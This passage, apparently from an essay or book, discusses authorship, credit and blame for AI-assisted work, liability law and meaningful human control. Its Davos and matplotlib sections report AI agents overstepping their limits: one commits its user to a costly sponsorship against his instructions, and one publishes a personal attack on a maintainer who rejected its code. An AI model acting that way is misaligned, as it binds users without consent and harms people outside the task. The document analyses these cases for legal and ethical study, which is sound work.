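Patent law gives much more weight to ideas. An inventor is the person who conceives an invention, and American courts define conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), scientists at a drug company had thought of treating HIV with AZT, and government scientists had tested whether it worked. The court held that the company's scientists were the only inventors for most of the patents. It added that a general goal or research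 plan would not have been enough.

A person can invent a machine that someone else builds, provided her idea is complete, but she is not usually the author of a novel that someone else writes from her complete idea.

Thaler also lost on patents in 2022, when a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. In February 2024, the US patent office issued guidance for people who invent with the help of AI. The office applied the test for human co-inventors, which is whether each made a significant contribution. Presenting a problem to an AI system was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

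The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. Because a tool can't be a co-inventor, the office now applies the co-inventor test only when several people work together. One person working with AI must have conceived the invention under the ordinary definition of conception.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it proposes one she would never have thought of. In 2024, her patent would have depended on whether she had contributed something significant, perhaps through her prompt or by modifying the molecule. Now she needs a definite idea of the whole invention. Reading the system's answer gives her one, but so would reading a rival's notebook, which wouldn't make her the inventor. Calling the system a tool doesn't solve the problem, because laboratory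 equipment doesn't normally propose the molecule.

Mukherjee and Chang would extend their copyright proposal to patents. The inventor would be the person who directed the work and put the invention into practice, even if the AI supplied the key insight.

### What prizes count as the human part

People who run prizes can set their own rules, and they disagree about which part of a work has to be human.

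| Prize | Rule on AI | What must be human |
|---|---|---|
| Nebula Awards, for science fiction and fantasy | A work is ineligible if its writer used a language model at any point in the writing | The whole writing process |
| Grammy Awards, for music | AI material is allowed, but the human contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the category | Whatever the category rewards, such as the lyrics or the performance |
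| Oscars, for film (2026 ceremony) | AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances | The heart of the film's creative authorship, as voters judge it |
| World Press Photo, for photojournalism | Entrants may not generate images or add content with AI | The record of what was in front of the camera |

The Nebula rule is the easiest to state, but it excludes a writer who asked a chatbot to suggest a character's name. In December 2025 the organisers first proposed to bar only works written entirely by AI and to make other writers disclose their use of it. Writers objected, and within days the organisers adopted the stricter rule. The Grammy rule follows authorship more closely, though someone has to decide what counts as meaningful. The photojournalism rule is meant to prevent deception. A photographer who added a convincing crowd by hand would have authored the picture, but it would still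 mislead people about what happened.

After Rie Kudan's novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, Kudan said that about 5% of the text came word for word from ChatGPT. She later said she had used it for the replies of a fictional chatbot. The Nebula rule would exclude such a book, even though letting a chatbot speak in its own flat style can be a writer's choice, much like quoting a real advertisement in a novel.

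Organisers can also disqualify a writer for something she didn't do. In November 2025, New Zealand's Ockham book awards rejected books by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because designers had used AI on the covers. The organisers had announced the rule after the covers were finished. The rule may be a sensible way to protect illustrators, but it doesn't address who wrote the stories.

Film voters face a problem closer to the one in Travis's recording. Adrien Brody won the 2025 Oscar for best actor for *The Brutalist*, in which the filmmakers had used AI to correct some of his Hungarian pronunciation. The timing and emotion were still his, but the Hungarian accent that voters heard was partly the software's work.

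### How writers judge their own text

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied whether writers consider AI-assisted text their own. They asked 176 people to write three texts of at least 200 words each: an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. The program offered help only on request, one sentence at a time, and writers could accept or ignore each suggestion. For half the participants, it imitated a sample of their earlier writing.

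On a seven-point scale, people's sense of owning the text was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They also reported about 0.9 points less effort with AI, but the quality of the writing stayed broadly similar. Presenting the program as a coach did not prevent the drop in people's sense of ownership.

These comparisons have a weakness, because each kind of help came with a different kind of document. People may feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal, regardless of who helps them. To separate the effect of the help from the effect of the document, the researchers would have needed some participants to write the proposal and the cover letter alone.

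The comparison between personalised and ordinary suggestions is cleaner, since both groups did the same tasks. Suggestions that imitated a writer's style raised her sense of ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of AI text she used by about five percentage points. Writers therefore felt more ownership of documents when they had written a smaller share of the words, just as Nadia's feeling of control over the robotic arm can be stronger when the machine does more.

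Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which making people write longer prompts restored some of the lost ownership. That effect seems more closely related to authorship, because a longer prompt usually contains more of the writer's own decisions.

In "The AI Ghostwriter Effect" (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people often did not consider themselves the owners of text that AI had written for them, but still did not publicly name the AI as its author.

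### A ghostwriter and a film director

Most of these disputes depend on the difference between controlling an idea and controlling its expression. Suppose a retired footballer talks to a ghostwriter for forty hours, and she turns the recordings into a memoir. He supplies the events and opinions, and she supplies the structure and nearly all the sentences. She wrote the book about his life, even if her contract gives him the copyright and puts only his name on the cover. If she had only transcribed his words and cut the repetitions, he would have written most of it.

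Replacing the ghostwriter with a language model doesn't make the sentences his. It only removes the other person who could have claimed them.

Copyright's distinction between ideas and expression suits works that people value for their expression, but it can mislead when they value the ideas. If a mathematician works out a proof and has a language model write it up, the proof is still hers, because readers care more about the reasoning than the prose. A novelist who supplied only the plot would have a much weaker claim to the novel.

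People readily call a film the director's own work, even though he may not write the script, operate the camera or appear on screen, and often asks for another take without knowing exactly what the actor will do. This makes directors a harder case, because their role seems similar to Allen's at his keyboard.

American judges have sometimes given control more weight than expression. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X* had written scenes and coached actors. An appeals court accepted that he had contributed expression but held that he was not an author of the film, partly because he did not control the whole. The court suggested that an author is usually the "master mind" behind a work.

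The director differs from Allen in how finely he can control the result. He can ask an actor to pause before the last word and keep everything else the same. The actor remembers the previous take, so each instruction builds on the one before. When Allen changed a prompt in 2022, Midjourney produced four new pictures, and details he liked could disappear along with those he didn't.

Newer image generators give users more control. A user who can move one lamp, darken one face and keep the rest of the picture has control much like a film director's. But a director's control doesn't make every part of a film the director's own work. The lead actor gave the performance and the composer wrote the music, and the credits name them both. With an image generator, there is no other person to name, so it is easy to credit the user for the parts she left alone as well as those she changed.

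## Blame and credit for what an AI system did

The user of an image generator is often the only person anyone could credit for a picture, and may also be the only one anyone could blame if it defames someone. Blame is easier to assign than credit, partly because people have long had to answer for things they didn't do themselves.

If a bakery's driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the cyclist can sue the bakery's owner. She has to pay, even though she wasn't involved in the accident, because the driver was doing his job. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". She would probably still have to pay if he had made a short detour to buy lunch, but not if he had taken the van to the seaside for the day, a trip judges call a "frolic".

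Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a similar rule in ancient Rome. Enslaved people had no legal personhood, but a master could give one of them a fund to trade with. If the master had ordered a deal, he was liable for all of it. Otherwise, he was liable only up to the value of the fund. Nobody can sue an AI system either, so someone it injures has to find a person or company to sue.

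These rules determine who pays without determining who did wrong. The bakery's owner may have hired a careful driver with a spotless record. It seems fair for her to pay, since she profits from the deliveries, but it would be odd to blame her for the accident.

### The responsibility gap

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody deserves blame. His argument has roughly these steps:

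1. We can fairly blame someone for what a machine did only if she had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. A learning machine changes with experience, so neither its makers nor its users can control or foresee everything it does.
3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.

Therefore, a learning machine can do harm for which nobody deserves blame.

If an ordinary lift falls because its maker used a weak cable, we can blame the maker. But a hospital lift that learns from its passengers' habits might send a patient who needs urgent surgery to an empty floor, even though its makers never wrote a rule telling it to do that and the porter only pressed a button. Matthias thought that the maker or operator of such a machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". Most of today's language models stop learning in this sense before their release,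 but their makers still can't predict every output, so the argument applies to them too.

Critics can argue that blame doesn't require foreseeing the specific harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but we blame her because she knew it might bite one. Developers and users likewise know that AI systems invent facts and exceed their instructions. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that such general foresight can give people a duty to take care, but adds that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the fault between a user and a developer who both had some foresight.

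The most important objection is that choosing to delegate is itself an act. The customer with the flooded kitchen didn't control what her agent wrote overnight, but she decided whether to use it, which passwords to give it and whether to go to bed while it worked. If those choices were careless, we can blame her for them even though she didn't write the messages, just as we can blame someone for lending his car to a drunk friend even though he didn't drive it.

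This objection answers much of Matthias's argument, but the wrong a person is guilty of can still be smaller than the wrong the AI system carried out. Suppose the customer's agent forges a plumber's report to support her claim. She would be guilty of fraud if she had forged it herself, but if she only failed to supervise the agent, she is guilty of carelessness, which is a smaller wrong. In that case, nobody intended the fraud. John Danaher called a similar problem the "retribution gap" in 2016, because people may want to punish someone for a wrong that no person committed.

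If she took every reasonable precaution, we can't even blame her for carelessness. That may be acceptable, since storms and well-designed bridges also cause harm that is no one's fault, and a rule like the bakery's can still get the victim paid. The remaining gap seems much narrower than the one Matthias described. It covers harm that happened despite reasonable care, and the part of a wrong beyond the carelessness that allowed it.

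### What lawmakers and courts have decided

California's legislature has barred one defense that exploits the gap. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by a 2025 bill known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect in January 2026.

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that they knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Their example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible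 for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

Under the California law, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI acted alone. Business groups worried that the bill would also stop defendants from presenting evidence about what an AI system had done, but defendants can dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened, and point to other people's fault. An injured person still has to prove her case. So California rejected the conclusion of Matthias's argument as a defence but lets defendants use his point about foresight.

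Judges have readily blamed lawyers who file court decisions invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it supplied cases that didn't exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. The lawyers kept defending the cases after the other side questioned them, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT made up the cases, but filing the brief was the lawyers' own action, and checking it was part of their job and would have taken a few minutes.

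Fault is harder to assign when a person has only seconds to react. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

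Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not on trial. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Electrek reports that Tesla has appealed.

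The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, for looking away, and the rest on Tesla, for how it had designed and sold a system that made looking away seem safe. These percentages don't measure how much of the driving McGee and the software each did.

Few juries have divided blame this way, because Tesla has usually settled such cases before trial. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a car that hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

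### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there, and went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from that March, describes how the agent found people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had got Heyneman a slot, but against his instructions, it had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

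Yao uses this case to test a way of dividing liability when an AI agent does harm. He sorts what people do with AI into three types:

- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** The person and the system each supply part of a plan. Either the system works out how to reach the person's goal, as in Heyneman's case, or the person acts on what the system recommends, as Schwartz did.
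- **Autonomous drift.** The system pursues an aim that the person never gave it.

Yao's main question is where the agent left the task its user had authorised. To answer it, he would have judges look through the agent's log for the step that did the harm and ask:

1. Did the user set a goal?
2. Does a chain of ordinary means and ends connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
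4. Was it a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or legally binding, and did the agent take it without asking?

Heyneman set the goal of getting a speaking slot, and paying for a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get one. Yao therefore treats the case as collaborative planning with an unauthorised means rather than as drift. The agent went outside its task when it committed Heyneman to the payment without asking him. Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods because she chose only the result. More of the fault would then lie with whoever built or supplied an agent that could commit its user to large sums with no spending limit or request for approval. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make deals, he would share the fault.

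The comparison with a contractor is incomplete, because an injured person can sue a contractor but not an AI agent. Yao needs a separate reason for making the developer pay, and the best one is that a request for approval is cheap to build. Andrew Lee, whose company made the agent, similarly suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send any without checking first. He also told CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. If Heyneman's request was ambiguous, he could be partly at fault.

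The Davos case also doesn't fit Yao's framework well, because the framework concerns liability for harm and the organisers wanted payment under an agreement. A judge would ask whether they could reasonably believe that Heyneman had authorised the offer. They couldn't see his private instructions, and American states have widely adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So a judge might hold him to a deal that, in Yao's analysis, went beyond what he had authorised.

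Whatever a court decided, agreeing to the sponsorship was not Heyneman's own action. He didn't choose it or know about it, and it went against what he had asked for. But he did go to sleep while an agent that could make promises in his name was negotiating with strangers, and he can fairly be held accountable for that.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Heyneman was the main victim of his own agent, but in February 2026 another agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had never agreed to deal with one. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code, which Willison (2026) describes in *12th February 2026* as a minor potential improvement in performance. After Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him and accusing him of prejudice.

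In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh recounts that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

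Nobody has confirmed this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. If the operator ordered the attack, they are to blame for it in much the same way as someone who pays a ghostwriter to insult a rival.

Yao assumes the agent acted without direction and divides the events into stages. The operator and the agent were planning collaboratively when the operator gave it the task. The agent moved toward drift when it turned a rejection into a personal attack, and it then published the attack without asking anyone. Yao thinks the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

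It is doubtful that this was drift, because the answer depends on how one describes the agent's goal, and the operator had described it loosely. If the goal was to contribute useful code, the attack was unrelated to it. If the goal was to get the agent's changes accepted, shaming the person who had rejected one was a means to that goal, as the sponsorship was a means to a speaking slot.

The classification matters because Yao compares drift to an employee's frolic, which would end the user's liability for the agent's conduct and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design. This would be too generous to the operator. An employer who tells her driver to go wherever he likes without asking her can't claim that he went somewhere unauthorized. It would also be hard to identify the right developer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can modify, and the operator switched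 between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. The operator's own choices, especially telling the agent not to ask, are a better basis for blame than how the agent's conduct is classified.

### How people divide the blame

Ordinary people also seem to care who chose the harmful means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with British and American adults. The first had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a story in which someone lost money because of a bank hack. They then rated how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved, how far it could have foreseen the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without it. The table shows the average blame ratings for the main versions of the story, on a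 scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | What happened in the story | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user asked an AI to make money, and it chose to hack bank accounts | User 45, AI 78 |
| 2 | A user told an AI to make money by hacking | User 87, AI 47 |
| 2 | A user asked an AI to make money, and it chose hacking | User 50, AI 74 |
| 2 | An AI chose both the goal and the hacking | User 49, AI 73 |
| 3 | An AI told a human to make money by hacking | Human 87, AI 57 |
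| 3 | An AI told a human to make money, and the human chose hacking | Human 94, AI 25 |
| 4 | A user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI knowing that it could do this | User 88, developer 78, AI 49 |
| 5 | A user asked for money, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out | User 28, model 70, tool 79 |

In the second study, the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the means. It hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal, so setting a harmless goal seems to have added nothing to it. Ratings of causation followed the same pattern. Participants still gave about 49 points of blame to a user who had asked for neither money nor hacking, perhaps because they blamed the person for using the system at all.

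The third study reversed the roles. People assigned 87 points of blame to a human who carried out an order to hack, and 47 to an AI that carried out the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse.

The last two studies are the most relevant to lawsuits. In another version of the fourth study, the developer had failed to test the AI for such dangers, and the user had asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. Including the developer in the story made participants hold the user less responsible but hardly affected their view of the AI. In the fifth study, describing the AI as two separate parts reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. A lawyer might therefore be able to reduce a jury's blame for her client just by describing the AI system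 in more detail.

All five studies used the same kind of crime, so people might judge a careless email or a car crash differently. Participants rated the AI because the researchers asked them to, so a high score doesn't show that they thought the AI could deserve punishment. The studies measured only blame, and people may divide credit by other standards.

### The achievement gap

In "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation can produce valuable results that are no longer anyone's achievement. They called this the inverse of the responsibility gap. To achieve something, a person must bring about a good result through her own ability, usually with some difficulty. A doctor who works out a puzzling diagnosis has achieved something. If software makes the diagnosis and she reads it to the patient, the patient benefits just as much,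 but the doctor has achieved less. Danaher and Nyholm worried that this loss of achievement would make work less meaningful.

The doctor might still achieve other things, such as persuading a frightened patient to accept treatment. So automation can move achievement to another part of the job. But that part counts as an achievement only if it is difficult and the person does it well.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, argued in "Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry" (2023) that someone who uses a language model can deserve full blame for a harmful text but only partial credit for a good one. Credit depends on skill and effort, which the model may have made unnecessary, but a person can be blamed for recklessness or negligence, which require neither.

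In "Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content" (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues tested the intuitions of 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a good text if the model had learned from her earlier writing. For harmful texts, the kind of model did not significantly affect blame, with a partial exception in China. This fits the idea that how much of a text reflects its user matters more for credit than for blame.

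A similar asymmetry exists without AI. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approved a profitable plan and didn't care how it would affect the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the plan helped. Indifference is a reason to blame someone for a harm but not to praise him for a benefit.

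### Two results from autumn 2026

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Much of the world's encryption depends on how slow it is to factor large numbers like this, which means finding the primes that were multiplied. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on 19 September 2026 with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines.

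It is natural to say that Weis factored the number, because people say the same of earlier record holders, whose computers also did the arithmetic. He supplied the goal and had the machines to pursue it. But he shares the credit with the mathematicians who devised the method, the programmers who wrote the software, and Claude, which adapted it. His share depends on what he contributed along the way. If he spotted why an early attempt was failing and redirected the agents, he deserves credit for that. If he had typed one request and waited, the result would show little about his ability, though he might still deserve credit for seeing that the factorization was possible.

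Blame would be divided differently. PostQuantum.com also reports Weis's warning that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Suppose a thief used the same agents to break a bank's key and empty its customers' accounts. She would be fully to blame for the theft, even if the agents had done all the programming, because she chose to steal. She would still deserve as little credit for the programming as an honest user would.

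Humans deserve even less credit for the second result. 3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a faster method. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input.

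Nobody at Anthropic can claim that core as their own discovery. The people who trained the model deserve credit for building something that could find it, just as a coach deserves credit for training a champion but not for winning the race. Anyone who checked the proof or made it easier to understand deserves credit for that work. The discovery itself seems to be a clear example of the achievement gap.

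If the proof had been wrong, however, the people who published it would have had to answer for the mistake. They didn't find the algorithm, but they chose to announce it and were able to have it checked. They could therefore have been blamed for a false announcement even though they deserve no credit for the discovery.

The two gaps also differ in how much they matter to other people. A person injured by an AI system needs compensation, so legislators have a reason to make somebody pay. When a theorem has no human discoverer, nobody needs compensation.

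### Whether the asymmetry is unfair

Priya, a junior analyst, has a language model write a report for her manager. If the report is brilliant, he says the AI wrote it, but if it contains an invented statistic, he says she should have checked. She could reasonably complain that she loses either way.

Her manager may still be applying the same standard in both cases by judging her on what she did. She handed in the statistic without checking it, but the brilliant analysis wasn't her work. If she had checked every figure, she would deserve credit for a reliable report, though not for the ideas in it.

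Saying that Priya gets full blame is also misleading, because she was only careless, whereas an analyst who made up the statistic herself would be dishonest. She therefore deserves less blame than an author would, just as she deserves less credit. The people who filed invented cases in *Mata* would likewise have deserved a much harsher penalty if they had written the fake decisions themselves.

Part of the asymmetry between blame and credit remains, because people expect checking and rarely praise it, but they notice when it fails. A pharmacist gets little praise for handing out the right pills ten thousand times, but a single wrong bottle can end her career. That may be hard on her, but it isn't arbitrary, since her job is to prevent that mistake and she has the training and time to do so.

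Blaming the person becomes unfair when they don't have the time or the means to check. If Priya's manager gives her forty AI-written reports a day to approve, she can't examine them properly, and most of the blame for an invented statistic should move to him. The same is true if the system hides its sources, or if an employer gives a blind assessor like Ruth no second way to check what a photograph shows. A company that boasts to its investors that AI has tripled its output can't fairly blame every error in that output on the employee who clicked "approve".

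## Meaningful human control over delegated action

An employee who has to approve forty reports a day is involved in all of them but has little control over them. Critics of autonomous weapons raised the same problem more than a decade ago. A soldier with a few seconds to confirm a target on a screen is involved in the attack but may know almost nothing about who is being targeted. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied the phrase to cars, medicine and AI assistants. Broadly, meaningful human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it.

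### What states have agreed

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, any one of which can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). They did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

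The experts finished their UN talks on AI weapons in September 2026. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from the text on the last day, including a requirement that a person review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

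On 21 November the member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, rather than begin those negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" at about 3:30 a.m. and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the outcome is undisputed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until they have a draft. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules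 that preserve meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats could argue about the phrase for years partly because it doesn't specify what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential answer. It builds on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which helped explain why the unused component in Nadia's robotic arm didn't affect whose act it was.

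Fischer and Ravizza held that a person is responsible for an act if she has "guidance control" over it, which requires two things. First, the process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act differently would change what she does in a fairly wide range of circumstances. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails this condition, even though he recognises the reason to go. Second, the process must be her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it by recognising that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it.

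Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended these conditions from one person's mind to whole systems of people, software and machines. Under the first condition, which they call tracking, a system under meaningful human control must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not if it were false. Likewise, a system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

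A system can produce good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

Tracking is similar to responding to what the user wants, but the relevant reasons may be someone else's, such as a designer's or a legislator's. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is late.

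The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible for using it well, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets both parts of the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to identify someone to blame, because a person who knows the weapon's limits and feels responsible for it has the knowledge and the motive to step in.

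A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. If a commander who doesn't care about the difference between civilians and soldiers knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell them apart, the weapon is under her control in this sense, and she is guilty of a deliberate crime.

"Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness" (Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, 2020) arranges reasons on a scale from immediate ("proximal") to distant ("distal"). A driver's intention to brake now is immediate, her plan to reach work by nine is more distant, and society's interest in safe roads is more distant still. An ordinary brake pedal responds only to the immediate intention. An automated car may take that control away from the driver yet respond better to her plan or to the public's interest in safety.

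### An agent that buys a flight

Leila lives in Manchester, and her sister is getting married in Lisbon at noon on Saturday. She tells an AI agent to buy her a flight that arrives by Friday evening and costs no more than £250. The agent reads the invitation in her email, compares the flights and pays £230 for one that lands at six on Friday.

This purchase meets the tracking condition if the agent would have responded to changes in Leila's reasons. If her sister had written that the wedding was now on Sunday, the agent would have considered Saturday flights or asked Leila about them. If every suitable flight had cost £900, it would have stopped and told her. The purchase also meets the tracing condition if Leila knows the agent can spend her money without asking, knows the ticket is non-refundable, and accepts that she will have to explain any mistake to her husband, who shares her bank account.

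Now suppose the agent ignores everything except price and buys the cheapest flight to Lisbon that week, which happens to be the same one. Leila gets the same ticket for £230 and may never notice a problem. But if a flight on Sunday had been £10 cheaper, the agent would have bought it and she would have missed the wedding. Tracking has failed, as it did in the program that looked for snow.

Tracking could also fail if the agent favours an airline that pays its developer a commission. The agent then responds to somebody's reasons, but probably not the ones that should count when it spends Leila's money. The account alone can't establish whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people have to decide this separately and may disagree.

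Tracing fails on its own only if the agent still responds to Leila's reasons as well as it did at first. Suppose it does, but Leila believes that the travel company's staff check every booking before any money leaves her account, and nothing on the company's website would correct her. The engineers know that nobody checks, but they assume that mistakes are the customers' problem. Leila feels responsible but doesn't understand the system, and the engineers who do understand it don't feel responsible. She still gets the right flight, but if an update later makes the agent worse, probably nobody will be watching for it.

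### Whether control makes an act one's own

A system can be under meaningful human control even when its acts are not any individual's own. For example, a bank's software might freeze a suspicious payment at three in the morning. The software responds to the bank's reasons for preventing fraud, and a risk manager, asleep at the time, understands it and answers for it. The freeze is at most the bank's act, not the manager's or the customer's.

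A person can also have poor control over an action that is still their own. A hunter hears a rustle in a dark wood, fires at it and wounds a walker. He clearly fired the shot, but his control over it was poor because it didn't respond to the walker's presence or to his own wish not to hurt anyone.

Leila's flight falls between these cases. Like the customer whose agent settled her dispute, she acted intentionally only under a general description, since she bought a flight to Lisbon but didn't choose the airline. The scale of reasons also lets us compare such cases. The more immediate the reasons an agent responds to, the more specifically we can describe the act and still count it as its user's own.

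But the reasons must be hers, and she must have acted on them. If the agent had bought the same ticket unasked, it might have tracked her reasons perfectly, but she would have done no more than Nadia does when an arm brings her water because she is thirsty.

### Reasons that form along the way

Leila knew what she wanted before the agent started, but writers and artists often don't. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that this makes the original tracking condition unsuitable for creative work. If tracking meant only that a system carries out an intention the person already has, it would miss the decisions they make in response to what the system produces.

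Suppose Marta starts a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper with the help of a language model. In one draft, the keeper's daughter tells a small lie that Marta hadn't asked for. The lie interests Marta more than the loneliness, so she cuts the storm she had planned and rebuilds the story around the lie. The finished story departs from her first idea, but her judgement shaped it throughout.

Cao proposes four conditions for such cases, under the name "dynamic-reflexive tracking":

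1. **Diachronic reason formation.** The creator's reasons can form and change as she works, and neither her first prompt nor her past preferences fix them.
2. **Reflective uptake.** She evaluates these changes and accepts, rejects or reinterprets them, so that the output doesn't simply reshape her tastes.
3. **Trajectory efficacy.** Her reasons can alter her later choices and the direction of the work.
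4. **Contestability and redirection.** She can reject an output, have the rejection affect what comes next, and start in a direction the system did not offer.

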